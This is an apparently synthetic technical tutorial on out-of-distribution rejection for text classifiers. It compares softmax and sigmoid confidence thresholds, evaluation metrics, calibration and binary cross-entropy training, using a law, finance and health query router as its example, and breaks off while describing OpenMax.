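# Rejecting out-of-distribution text with confidence thresholds: one global threshold or one per class

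## What a text classifier does with text outside its classes

Text classification assigns a text to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the possible subjects of a news story or purposes of a customer's message. A developer collects labelled examples of each class and trains a model on them. The model then gives every new text one score per class and picks the class with the highest score, even when the text belongs to none of the classes.

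A classifier might send each incoming query to one of three specialised chatbots, for law, finance or health. If someone asks who won last night's football match, the classifier can still choose only among those three, so it sends the question to the chatbot whose class scores highest. Such designs assume that every class seen in use was also seen in training. In *DOC*, a paper on sorting documents when new topics keep appearing, Shu, Xu and Liu (2017) call this the closed-world assumption.

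Users often break that assumption because few of them know exactly what a system can do. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) built a test collection for this problem, known as CLINC150, in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. It covers 150 intents (things a user may want done, such as moving money between accounts) and adds 1,200 queries that match none of them, such as "how are my sports teams doing".

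Adding a "reject" output lets a classifier turn away text that fits none of its classes. In *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (Šléher, Brach and colleagues, 2026), the router's job is to assign each query to law, finance or healthcare, or to reject it. A rejected query can go to a person or a general-purpose model, or get a reply explaining what the system covers.

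### Which texts a classifier should reject

An in-distribution (ID) text belongs to one of the trained classes and resembles the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) text is unlike the training data. For a router, the most important OOD texts are those that belong to none of the trained classes, often called out-of-domain or out-of-scope.

*Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran, Baran and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes semantic shift, where new classes appear, from background shift, where the classes stay the same but the source or style of the text changes. A classifier trained to tell positive from negative film reviews meets background shift when it receives a restaurant review. It may still classify the review correctly, so it is less clear that it should reject it.

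OOD text also varies in how far it lies from the known classes. Baran and colleagues trained a classifier on headlines from seven news categories. Their near-OOD text, which resembles the known classes in topic or style, was headlines from ten other categories and tweets on similar topics. Their far-OOD text was reviews of films, hotels and restaurants, and they put text in other languages in a separate group. They drew these lines by intuition, and there is no sharp boundary. For the law, finance and health router, the football question is fairly far. A question about which machine-learning model best predicts share prices is near because it shares words with finance, and shared words make near-OOD queries hard to reject.

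Misclassifying an ID text is a separate problem. For example, whether a divorce settlement is taxable could be a question for the law chatbot or the finance chatbot, and a classifier may pick the wrong one. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treats detecting such errors and detecting OOD inputs as two tasks. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can abstain, uses the term ambiguity rejection for inputs where the model cannot tell the known classes apart, and novelty rejection for inputs too unlike the training data. Low confidence can come from either cause, and a confidence threshold does not show which. A router needs this distinction because it should ask for more detail on the tax question but refuse the football question.

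OOD detection and filtering unsafe content are different tasks. Llama-Guard-3-8B is a language model fine-tuned to flag unsafe text. In *Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models*, Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2025) ran it on harmless questions outside law, finance and health. It flagged 0.10 percent of 2,032 general web questions and none of 128 questions about machine learning. A safety filter should let these questions through, but a router that covers only law, finance and health should reject them. Conversely, a request for help hiding assets from a court is unsafe, but its subject is plainly law.

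### From scores to a decision

A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. Two functions turn logits into probabilities, and the choice between them matters a good deal for rejection.

Softmax converts all the logits together. With three classes and logits z₁, z₂ and z₃, the probability of class k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)).

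The results always sum to 1. The sigmoid converts each logit separately, without regard to the others:

sₖ = 1 / (1 + exp(−zₖ)).

Suppose the football question gets logits of −1 for law, −2 for finance and −3 for health. Softmax converts these to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while sigmoids give 0.27, 0.12 and 0.05. Both put law first, but the softmax score suggests moderate support for law, while the sigmoid scores suggest that the text belongs to none of the three classes. The results differ because softmax scores always sum to 1 across the known classes, whatever the text is about. Sigmoid scores can also be high on unfamiliar text.

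Confidence is the highest of these class probabilities, whichever function produced them. The basic rejection rule compares it with a threshold t, a minimum that the developer sets:

- if the confidence is at least t, predict the class with the highest probability;
- if it is below t, reject.

With t = 0.5, the softmax version of the classifier sends the football question to the law chatbot and the sigmoid version rejects it. In *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues give the rule in this form and trace the idea to work by C. K. Chow in 1957 and 1970. A higher t should leave fewer errors among the accepted texts but cause more rejections. With three classes, softmax confidence is never below one third, so a t below one third rejects nothing.

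Chow's rule is optimal when the probabilities are the true ones and every input belongs to a known class. OOD text violates the second condition, and neural networks often violate the first by giving high softmax probabilities to inputs unlike anything in the training data. The rule is therefore a heuristic for OOD text, and whether it works has to be tested.

### Working without OOD examples

Nobody can list in advance everything that users will type, so off-topic texts collected to train a fourth class cannot cover every case. Šléher and colleagues (2025) define the task as one where training data exist for each domain but not for OOD queries. In *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, a study of image classifiers, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) also say that developers either have no prior knowledge of the OOD inputs or face a space too large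 to sample.

Collecting even a modest set of out-of-scope queries takes work. When Larson and colleagues asked crowd workers for queries outside their 150 intents, only about 69 percent of the results really fell outside. They ended up with 100 out-of-scope queries for training, which most developers lack, and another 100 for validation, the stage at which a developer tunes settings before the final test. They then picked the threshold that scored best on validation data, with "out of scope" counted as an intent of its own. With that threshold, a classifier based on the language model BERT named the right intent for 96.2 percent of in-scope queries and rejected 52.3 percent of the out-of-scope ones.

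A developer without out-of-distribution (OOD) examples has to choose the threshold from in-distribution (ID) data alone. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, point out that image benchmarks often set a different threshold for each OOD dataset, using that same dataset. A deployed system has one setting for all inputs. Humblot-Renaux et al. recommend tuning it on ID data, or on a separate OOD collection that is not used in the final test.

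### Measuring the result at one threshold

Suppose a tester sends 400 labelled texts to the router, 100 from each of the three classes and 100 OOD, with the threshold fixed at 0.8. Each row of this made-up table shows where the texts of one kind went.

| True kind | To law | To finance | To health | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 84 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Finance | 6 | 80 | 0 | 14 |
| Health | 0 | 2 | 94 | 4 |
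| OOD | 10 | 14 | 6 | 70 |

**ID accuracy** is the share of ID texts that the classifier assigns to the right class, with rejected ID texts counted as wrong. Here it is 84 + 80 + 94 = 258 out of 300, or 86 percent.

**The false rejection rate** is the share of ID texts that the threshold rejects, here 30 out of 300 (10 percent). Another 12 ID texts (4 percent) were accepted but went to the wrong chatbot. Without the threshold, some of the 30 rejected texts would probably have gone to the wrong chatbot too. Rejecting those did some good, but the false rejection rate doesn't distinguish them from texts that would have gone to the right chatbot.

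The **false acceptance rate** is the share of OOD texts that the classifier accepts, here 30 of 100, or 30 percent. Many papers instead report the share it rejects, 70 percent, as OOD accuracy or OOD recall.

Any one of these figures is easy to perfect if the others are ignored. For example, a router that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero. Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, came close to this in a 2026 test by Šléher and colleagues, who prompted it to choose among the four outcomes. It rejected 99.97 percent of OOD queries but put only 18.11 percent of ID queries in the right domain. How to weigh the two errors depends on the application. Larson and colleagues consider false acceptance worse because the user gets a completely wrong response, whereas a user whose query is wrongly rejected can rephrase it.

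**Macro-F1** summarizes the results in one number, the average of the classes' F1 scores. Precision is, of the texts given a label, the share that should have it. Recall is, of the texts that should have a label, the share that get it. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Shu and colleagues count rejection as one more class, which makes four here. Every row and column of this table totals 100, so each class's precision equals its recall, and the F1 scores are 0.84, 0.80, 0.94 and 0.70. Their average is 0.82.

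Unlike the three rates, macro-F1 depends on the mix of texts in the test. If the tester had sent 1,000 OOD texts and the router had treated them in the same proportions, false acceptance would still be 30 percent, but macro-F1 would drop to about 0.65 because more OOD texts would land in each class. Law, for example, would receive 100 OOD texts alongside 84 correct ones. Two macro-F1 scores are comparable only if the tests had a similar share of OOD text.

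### Measuring the ranking instead

Most papers on OOD detection lead with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or **AUROC**, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of ID texts accepted against the share of OOD texts accepted at every possible threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe AUROC more simply as the probability that a randomly chosen ID text has higher confidence than a randomly chosen OOD text. It is 50 percent for pure guessing and 100 percent for perfect separation.

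Suppose three ID texts have confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and two OOD texts have 0.70 and 0.40. The ID text has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of one ID and one OOD text, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83 percent. A threshold of 0.65 rejects one of the three ID texts and accepts one of the two OOD texts.

Suppose the five confidences all fell in the top tenth of the scale, at 0.995, 0.990 and 0.960 for the ID texts and 0.970 and 0.940 for the OOD texts. Their order would be unchanged, so the AUROC would still be 83 percent, but the threshold of 0.65 would accept every text. AUROC measures how well the scores rank texts, not whether a particular threshold is good or where on the scale a good one would lie. According to Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, a perfect AUROC means only that at least one error-free threshold exists for the test data. Someone still has to find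 that threshold, usually without seeing the OOD texts.

Within those limits, AUROC is useful for comparing kinds of text. In the news experiment by Baran and colleagues, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 74.2 percent on headlines from the unused categories and 74.8 percent on tweets, both near-OOD. On the three far-OOD review collections, its AUROC was between 84.2 and 96.6 percent.

The same formula also applies to detecting ordinary mistakes. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) explains that only the labels differ, "outlier or not" for one task and "wrong or right" for the other. The results can differ a lot, so a high score on one task is poor evidence about the other. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on 15 of the 20 topics in a collection of newsgroup posts and held out the other five. Softmax confidence separated the classifier's right answers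 from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 89 percent, but separated known topics from held-out ones with an AUROC of only 75 percent.

To evaluate decisions as well as rankings, many papers also report **false acceptance at 95 percent ID acceptance**. The tester lowers the threshold until 95 percent of ID texts pass, then counts the OOD texts that also pass. In the table above, a threshold of 0.8 accepted 270 of 300 ID texts, or 90 percent. Accepting 95 percent, or 285, requires a lower threshold, so more than 30 OOD texts may pass. The 95 percent includes ID texts assigned to the wrong class, so ID accuracy can be lower.

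This figure can be high even when the AUROC is respectable. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a detector built on softmax confidence, with an image classifier trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. On photographs of house numbers, its AUROC was 89.90 percent, which is in the range Hendrycks and Gimpel tentatively label "good". With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of ID images, ODIN also accepted 50.92 percent of the house numbers.

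The usual abbreviation for this measure, FPR@95 (false positive rate at 95 percent true positives), has two meanings. Some authors treat ID inputs as the positive class, so it means the share of OOD inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95 percent of ID inputs, as in the previous paragraphs. Others treat OOD inputs as positive, so it means the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95 percent of OOD inputs. A developer can set the threshold for the first version from ID data alone, but the second requires OOD examples. Lee and colleagues report the share of OOD inputs detected, which is the complement of the first version, so their 14.0 percent for one standard image classifier corresponds to a false acceptance rate of 86 percent.

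## Why softmax gives unfamiliar text high probabilities

A softmax probability is a class's share of a fixed total. When a text fits none of the classes, one of them can still get most of the total because the others fit even worse. The formula alone can cause this, and standard training makes it more common.

### What the formula discards

With K classes, softmax computes the probability of class k by dividing exp(zₖ), where zₖ is the logit for that class, by the sum exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K). Adding the same constant c to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Since exp(z + c) = exp(c) × exp(z), the factor exp(c) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels.

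Suppose the router gives one text logits of 2, −3 and −3 for law, finance and health, and gives another text −4, −9 and −9. The second set is the first with 6 subtracted from each logit. Both texts get the same softmax probability for law:

1 / (1 + 2 × exp(−5)) = 0.987.

If a logit is evidence for or against a class, the second text has evidence against all three. Sigmoids would distinguish the two texts, giving law a probability of 0.88 for the first and 0.02 for the second. Softmax probabilities only compare the classes with each other, so they can't show whether a text belongs to any of them.

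Softmax confidence depends only on the top logit's lead over each of the others and the number of classes. With three classes, a lead of 1 over both rivals gives a confidence of 0.58, a lead of 2 gives 0.79 and a lead of 3 gives 0.91. With 150 classes, as in CLINC150, a lead of 5 over every rival gives only 0.50. A confidence of 0.9 requires a lead of 2.9 with three classes and 7.2 with 150.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) describes the same loss of information in terms of an input's energy, defined as −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)), which is low when at least one logit is high. The logarithm of softmax confidence equals the top logit plus the energy. For the two texts above, the sums are 2 − 2.013 and −4 + 3.987, both −0.013. Known inputs tend to have a higher top logit and a lower energy, so adding the two cancels part of the difference between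 known and unfamiliar inputs. In one example, an image classifier had a confidence of 1.0 on a photograph from a known class and 0.99 on a house number, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six collections of OOD images, replacing softmax confidence with energy cut the average false acceptance rate at 95 percent ID acceptance from 51 to 33 percent.

Energy did worse than softmax confidence in a small test on text. In *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP*, Yang, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2026) trained BERT and GPT-2 on abstracts from 132 subject categories of the preprint server arXiv and held out 44 other categories. They measured open-set accuracy at a threshold picked on validation data that included unknown categories. For BERT, softmax confidence scored 0.320, the top logit 0.319 and energy 0.172. GPT-2's scores followed much the same pattern. Yang and colleagues blame these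 poor scores on the small models and the overlap between subjects such as statistics and mathematics, so the test is weak evidence against energy in general.

The overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, may not always carry much information. The standard training loss is computed from the softmax probabilities, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the loss either. The loss therefore doesn't require a logit of −4 to mean "probably not law".

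### How training widens the gaps

The standard loss for softmax classifiers is cross-entropy, which for one text is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. A text that the classifier already gets right with p = 0.987 still has a loss of 0.0134. Doubling the weights of the last layer would double every logit (ignoring any constant terms), which would widen the correct class's lead from 5 to 10 and raise p to 0.9999. The loss would fall to 0.00009, but no prediction would change. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, so it keeps enlarging the logits of texts that the classifier already gets right.

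*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that this growth never ends for a linear classifier trained without a penalty on large weights, on data that a linear boundary can separate without error, because no finite set of weights minimises the loss. The weights grow slowly, as the logarithm of the number of training steps, so going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 adds about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. The proof extends to several classes and, under restrictive conditions, to a single trained layer inside a deep network. Developers usually fine-tune a text classifier for only a few passes over the data, often with a penalty on large weights, which limits how large its logits become.

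*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes the same tendency in deep networks. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can lower the loss further by raising confidence. In a 110-layer image classifier, test error fell from 29 to 27 percent during a phase of training when cross-entropy on the test images got worse. A developer who keeps the most accurate version of a model may therefore keep an overconfident one. Guo and colleagues also found that a weaker penalty on large weights made the predicted probabilities less reliable.

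The enlarged weights also apply to OOD text. Suppose that early in training, the football question's logit for law is 1 higher than its logits for finance and health, which gives a confidence of 0.58. If further training triples the logits of every text, the gap becomes 3 and the confidence rises to 0.91, though the classifier has learned nothing about football. Real training does not scale every text's logits equally, but if a text shares features with the law examples, its logits will grow with theirs.

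### Inputs far from the training data

In a large family of neural networks, confidence rises as inputs get stranger. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Inside each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the input's components plus a constant.

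As an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually enters and stays in a region where each logit changes at a constant rate. In almost every direction, one class has the highest rate, so its lead grows without limit. The theorem states that for almost any x and any ε > 0, there is an α and a class k for which the softmax probability of k at αx is at least 1 − ε. It requires only that no two classes have identical weights in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition.

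Suppose the three logits along one such path are 0.3α, 0.1α and 0.1α. At α = 10, the largest logit leads the others by 2 and the confidence is 0.79. At α = 50, the lead is 10 and the confidence is 0.9999, so no threshold below 0.9999 would reject the input, even though it has only moved further from the data. Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function networks, which give every class a probability near 1/K far from the data because the influence of each training example fades with distance.

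The theorem does not carry over directly to text. It requires inputs that can grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues point out that even images fail this condition because pixel values have a fixed range. A text model looks up each piece of a word in a fixed table of vectors, so its inputs cannot be scaled up indefinitely either. BERT and similar models also rescale their features at every layer, and many use smoother functions than ReLU. In BERT's standard classification head, a tanh function keeps each of the 768 final features between −1 and 1, so the logits cannot exceed a fixed limit.

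Even with that ceiling, unfamiliar text can get a high probability without being infinitely far away, because a lead of 5 already gives 0.987. If the weights for law and finance differ by only 0.02 per feature on average, law's lead over finance can reach 768 × 0.02, or about 15.

Overlap with the known classes is a more likely cause for text. According to *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026), Pearce and colleagues found in 2021 that overlap in a network's final features matters more than overconfidence on inputs far from the training data. OOD inputs also tend to produce weaker activations because they lack the features the network learned to detect. On this account, the football question should usually get a smaller lead than a real law question. The share-price question could get as large a lead as a real finance question because it uses finance vocabulary.

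### A misleading level and a useful ranking

If activations are weaker on OOD text, a classifier should tend to be less confident on it than on ID text, even when its confidence is still high. Hendrycks and Gimpel found this pattern in 2016, when they proposed the highest softmax probability as a baseline for OOD detection. One of their classifiers, trained on handwritten digits, averaged 91 percent confidence on random noise. Their results on text follow.

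| Training task | OOD text | Classes | Lowest possible confidence | Mean confidence on OOD text | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | Product reviews | 2 | 50% | 62% | 95% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | Snippets from professional critics | 2 | 50% | 63% | 94% |
| Topic of newsgroup posts | 5 held-out topics | 15 | 7% | 65% | 75% |
| Subject of Reuters stories | 2 held-out subjects | 6 | 17% | 72% | 92% |
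| Subject of Reuters stories | 12 held-out subjects | 40 | 2.5% | 47% | 95% |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | Tweets | 45 | 2% | 81% | 80% |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | Weblogs | 45 | 2% | 93% | 61% |

The last two columns measure different things. A story from a held-out Reuters subject belongs to none of the 40 trained subjects, so the predicted subject is always wrong, yet the mean confidence was 47 percent. That greatly overstates the classifier's chance of being right. The ranking was still very good, with an AUROC of 95 percent.

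The film-review results are less impressive than they look, because a mean confidence of 62 percent is fairly low when the minimum is 50. Product reviews are also an example of background shift rather than new classes. The ranking was poor on the weblogs, which Hendrycks and Gimpel note were unusually close in style to the newspaper text. In the newsgroup test, mean confidence was higher on posts about held-out topics (65 percent) than on known-topic posts that the classifier got wrong (53 percent).

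These classifiers were tiny by current standards, and most of those for sentiment and topics averaged word vectors or had a single hidden layer. Later encoders rank OOD text better on at least one benchmark. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, Rafe and Das (2026) tested models on 600 CLINC150 queries from the 150 known intents and 200 out-of-scope ones. A fine-tuned BERT had an AUROC of 97.5 percent, and DeBERTa-v3-large, a newer and larger encoder, had 98.9 percent. A logistic regression on sentence embeddings from a small model reached 95.5 percent. Gemma-4-31B, a language model with no training on the task, reached 90.2 percent when they read its confidence from the probabilities of the options, although its top probability was at least 0.999 on 96 percent of the queries.

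Language models used as classifiers also keep some unwarranted confidence when the OOD text is plausible for the field. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test on symptom reports, such as migraine, that belonged to none of the six trained classes. The study measured entropy, which for six classes reaches its maximum of 2.58 bits when a model spreads its probability evenly. With probabilities taken from the logits, four models had entropies between 1.0 and 2.1 bits. A model that put 84 percent on one class and spread the rest evenly over the other five would have an entropy of 1.0 bit. With about 52 percent on one class and the rest spread evenly, the entropy would be 2.1 bits.

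A threshold can work even if the confidence is not a true probability, as long as the confidence ranks texts well. But a threshold of 0.5 does not mean "more likely right than wrong" for OOD text, and a value that works for one classifier may fail for another. In a test by Yang and colleagues with 132 classes, the accuracy of softmax confidence dropped sharply once the threshold went above 0.2, while the three-class router would reject nothing at 0.2.

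### Calibration and temperature scaling

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error. To compute it, a tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Suppose one of two bins holds 150 texts, with an average confidence of 0.96 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other holds 50, with an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60. The error is 0.75 × 0.06 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.07, or 7 percentage points.

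Temperature scaling is the simplest common remedy. A developer divides every logit by one number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)).

A temperature T above 1 shrinks the gaps between the class scores and lowers confidence. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled validation texts, without changing the rest of the model. The ranking of the classes for each text stays the same, so accuracy does too. Guo and colleagues used this method to reduce calibration error from 8.0 to 4.1 percent on a 20-topic newsgroup collection and from 6.6 to 1.8 percent on the sentiment of film reviews.

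Calibration methods assume that the validation and test texts come from the same distribution as the training texts, and OOD text breaks that assumption. A classifier that routes law, finance and health questions can be perfectly calibrated on those topics and still give football questions a confidence of 0.9. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) reports a calibration error of 0.094 for a Llama-3.2-3B model fine-tuned on five classes, and recommends accepting predictions automatically above 0.9 and sending those below 0.7 to a person. That error was measured on texts from the five classes, so it cannot show how many other texts would score above 0.9.

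The right temperature also depends on the number of classes. Kev-9B, an open model that chooses among options supplied with each request, comes with a stored temperature of 2.30. On the 150 intents of CLINC150, Rafe and Das measured a calibration error of 0.377 with that setting and 0.051 with T = 1. They conclude that a temperature fitted with few options does not transfer to 150. This follows from the softmax formula, in which dividing a lead of 5 by 2.3 lowers confidence from 0.99 to 0.81 with three classes, but from 0.50 to 0.06 with 150.

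No temperature can separate the two texts from the start of this section. If their logits differ by a constant c, dividing by T leaves a difference of c/T, which is still the same for every class, so softmax discards it. With T = 2.5, the top probability for both texts drops from 0.987 to 0.787. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling does not need the logits, because raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the same answer. Temperature scaling therefore cannot recover information that softmax has already discarded.

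Temperature can still improve the ranking a little when there are three or more classes, because it changes how much the lower-scoring classes affect the confidence. Suppose one text's top logit exceeds the other two by 3 and 3, and another's exceeds them by 2.2 and 10. Their confidences are 0.91 and 0.90. With T = 4 they become 0.51 and 0.60, so the order reverses. The detector ODIN uses this effect by applying a temperature and, as *Igeood* (2022) describes, also makes a small change to each input before scoring it. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) attributes ODIN's success mainly to the temperature, which moves the softmax score back towards the logits.

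It moves back only part of the way. When T is very large, the top probability is approximately

1/K + (top logit − average logit) / (K × T),

so ranking by confidence becomes ranking by how far the top logit stands above the average. A common shift moves the top logit and the average equally. For the texts with logits (2, −3, −3) and (−4, −9, −9), the difference is 3.33 in both cases.

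## Training with binary cross-entropy instead of softmax

The softmax loss depends only on the differences between logits, so a logit of −4 has no fixed meaning by itself. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and uses a sigmoid to convert each logit into a probability. Each logit therefore has a meaning of its own, and the classifier can give every class a low probability.

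### The loss and the one-versus-rest layer

In DOC, Shu and colleagues replaced the usual softmax output with m sigmoids, one for each of the m classes. All the sigmoids use the same features of the text. In DOC these features come from a convolutional network, which scans for short patterns of words, but other encoders would work too. Shu and colleagues call the output a one-versus-rest layer, because the sigmoid for law, for example, learns to separate law from the rest of the classes. Other papers call it one-vs-all. For n training texts, the loss is

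Loss = Σᵢ Σⱼ [ −1(yⱼ = i) log sᵢⱼ − 1(yⱼ ≠ i) log(1 − sᵢⱼ) ],

where i runs over the classes, j runs over the texts, yⱼ is the class of text j, and sᵢⱼ is the sigmoid of class i on text j. The symbol 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Each text is therefore a positive example for its own class, where a low sigmoid is costly, and a negative example for every other class, where a high sigmoid is costly.

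Suppose a law question starts with logits of 0 for law, finance and health, so each sigmoid is 0.5. The slope of the binary cross-entropy loss for each logit is the sigmoid minus its target, which is 1 for law and 0 for the others. That gives −0.5 for law and 0.5 for finance and health. If training could change the logits directly, subtracting each slope from its logit would give 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. With softmax, the slopes are −0.67, 0.33 and 0.33, so the same step gives 0.67, −0.33 and −0.33. The softmax changes always add up to zero, so the softmax loss never pushes all the logits down together.

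The two losses differ much more on the texts from the previous section, with logits of (2, −3, −3) and (−4, −9, −9). If both are law questions in the training data, softmax cross-entropy gives each a loss of 0.013 and hardly changes their logits. BCE gives the first a loss of 0.22 and the second a loss of 4.02, because the second text's law sigmoid is only 0.018. Training then raises the second text's law logit sharply. After training has done this for all the law examples, a law logit of −4 is evidence that a text is unlike them. With a threshold of 0.5 on the top sigmoid, the classifier rejects a new query with logits of (−4, −9, −9) and accepts one with (2, −3, −3).

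A model also learns more from negative examples when trained with BCE. Jang and Kim (2020), in *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition*, point out that softmax can push the probabilities of the wrong classes towards zero without lowering their logits much. If a law question has logits of 8 for law, 2 for finance and 2 for a third class, its softmax probability for finance is 0.002, so training barely reduces the finance logit. The sigmoid of that logit is 0.88, so BCE reduces it strongly.

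DOC rejects a text if every sigmoid output is below the threshold for its class, and otherwise predicts the class with the highest output. It never assigns two classes to one text, although sigmoids would allow that.

When there are many classes, each sigmoid in this layer is trained on far more negatives than positives. With 150 equally common intents, as in CLINC150, the ratio is 149 to 1. The imbalance is worse for rare classes. *Open-World Lifelong Graph Learning* (Hoffmann, Galke and Scherp, 2023) describes gDOC, a version of DOC for graph data that weights each class in the loss by the share of training examples outside it. A class with 10 percent of the examples gets a weight of 0.9, and one with 70 percent gets 0.3.

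### Open space risk

Shu and colleagues justify the sigmoid layer with the idea of open space risk, which comes from work on images by Scheirer and colleagues in 2013. Open space is the part of the input space where a classifier has few or no training examples. The risk is that the classifier assigns large parts of it to a known class. Jang and Kim measure this risk for a class as a fraction:

open space risk = (open space assigned to the class) / (all space assigned to the class).

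A softmax classifier without a threshold assigns every point to some class, however far the point is from the training data. A classifier with one sigmoid per class and a threshold of 0.5 assigns a point to a class only if that class's logit is at least 0, so it rejects points whose logits are all negative. In a standard network, however, each sigmoid's boundary is flat in the space of final features, so the class includes everything on one side of it, at any distance. Jang and Kim therefore put a small network before each sigmoid so that the boundary can curve around the training data.

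Shu and colleagues also see a risk near the boundary, because training pushes the positive examples far above it and may leave a wide gap with no training texts. If every finance question in the training data has a finance sigmoid above 0.95, a threshold of 0.5 still accepts texts that score 0.6. DOC raises the threshold to close this gap, computing a separate one for each class. No threshold can remove texts that score as high as the training examples but lie far beyond them. Jang and Kim's definition of open space excludes these texts, because it covers only accepted points that score lower than the training examples.

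*SLOVA* (Wójcik, Grela and colleagues, 2022) shows that sigmoids can be overconfident on inputs far from the training data. It extends Hein and colleagues' theorem on ReLU networks to sigmoids, where each class's probability approaches either 0 or 1 as an input moves away from the data. If the two limits are equally likely and independent across K classes, all the sigmoids go to 0 with probability 1/2ᴷ, which is one in eight for three classes and less than one in a thousand for ten. Otherwise, the top sigmoid approaches 1. The assumption of even odds is crude, but when Wójcik and colleagues moved away from test images in random directions, average confidence likewise rose towards 1 after an initial drop. Like the theorem about softmax, this one does not carry over directly to text.

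Their remedy is to score each class by the probability that it applies and the others do not, multiplying its sigmoid by one minus each of the other sigmoids. If law and finance both have sigmoids of 0.9 and health has 0.05, the highest sigmoid is 0.9, but the highest new score is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.95, or about 0.09. A router using this score would reject the question about taxing a divorce settlement, which is ambiguous but belongs to known classes. The score does little to reject an out-of-distribution text that strongly resembles just one class.

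### Where sigmoids help and where they don't

All the negative examples come from the other known classes, so it's not obvious how a classifier could learn to reject text that belongs to none of them. One way is illustrated by a toy model in which each legal word adds 2 to the law logit and subtracts 3 from the finance and medicine logits. Financial and medical words do the same for their own classes. The table gives the results for four texts.

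| Vocabulary | Logits (law, finance, health) | Top softmax probability | Top sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One legal word | (2, −3, −3) | 0.987 | 0.88 |
| Two legal words, one financial, one medical | (−2, −7, −7) | 0.987 | 0.12 |
| No relevant words | (0, 0, 0) | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Two financial words | (−6, 4, −6) | 0.9999 | 0.98 |

The second text mixes the vocabularies of all three classes. Each class's words count against the other two, so every logit is negative and the sigmoids reject the text. Softmax gives it the same confidence as the first text. BCE should help in cases like this, though a real law question about hospital finances might contain the same mixture and be wrongly rejected.

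With softmax, the third text has a top probability of 0.33, so any threshold above 1/3 rejects it. Its sigmoids are exactly 0.5, so it passes a threshold of 0.5. A trained classifier would probably give this text lower sigmoids. If three classes are equally common and a text has no features that help distinguish them, setting each sigmoid to 1/3 minimises BCE. Softmax would also give each class 1/3, so BCE has no advantage on text without familiar features.

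The fourth text could be the question about which machine-learning model best predicts share prices. Its financial words push the finance sigmoid close to 1, because that sigmoid only learned to separate finance from law and health, and financial words are enough for that. No negative example for finance in the training data used these words, so BCE never penalized a high finance output for them.

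### Controlled comparisons with softmax

These arguments are reasons to choose BCE, but they aren't evidence that it rejects more OOD text than softmax. Results for complete systems don't settle the question either, because a comparison of different routers can't isolate the effect of the loss. In the benchmark Šléher and colleagues built to compare whole routers, BERT models trained with BCE accepted most OOD queries, so BCE doesn't guarantee rejection.

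DOC's main comparison has the same limitation. Shu and colleagues compared it with OpenMax, a method that Bendale and Boult published in 2016 for images. OpenMax starts with a trained softmax classifier and adds rejection afterwards, in four steps:

1. For each class, average the logits of the training examples that the classifier gets right.
2. Fit a Weibull distribution, which describes extreme values, to the largest distances between those examples and their class average.
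3. For a new input, use its distance from the class average to estimate how likely it is to be an outlier. Move that share of the class's logit to an extra "unknown" class.
4. Apply softmax to all the logits, including the new one, and reject the input if "unknown" wins or if the top probability is too low.

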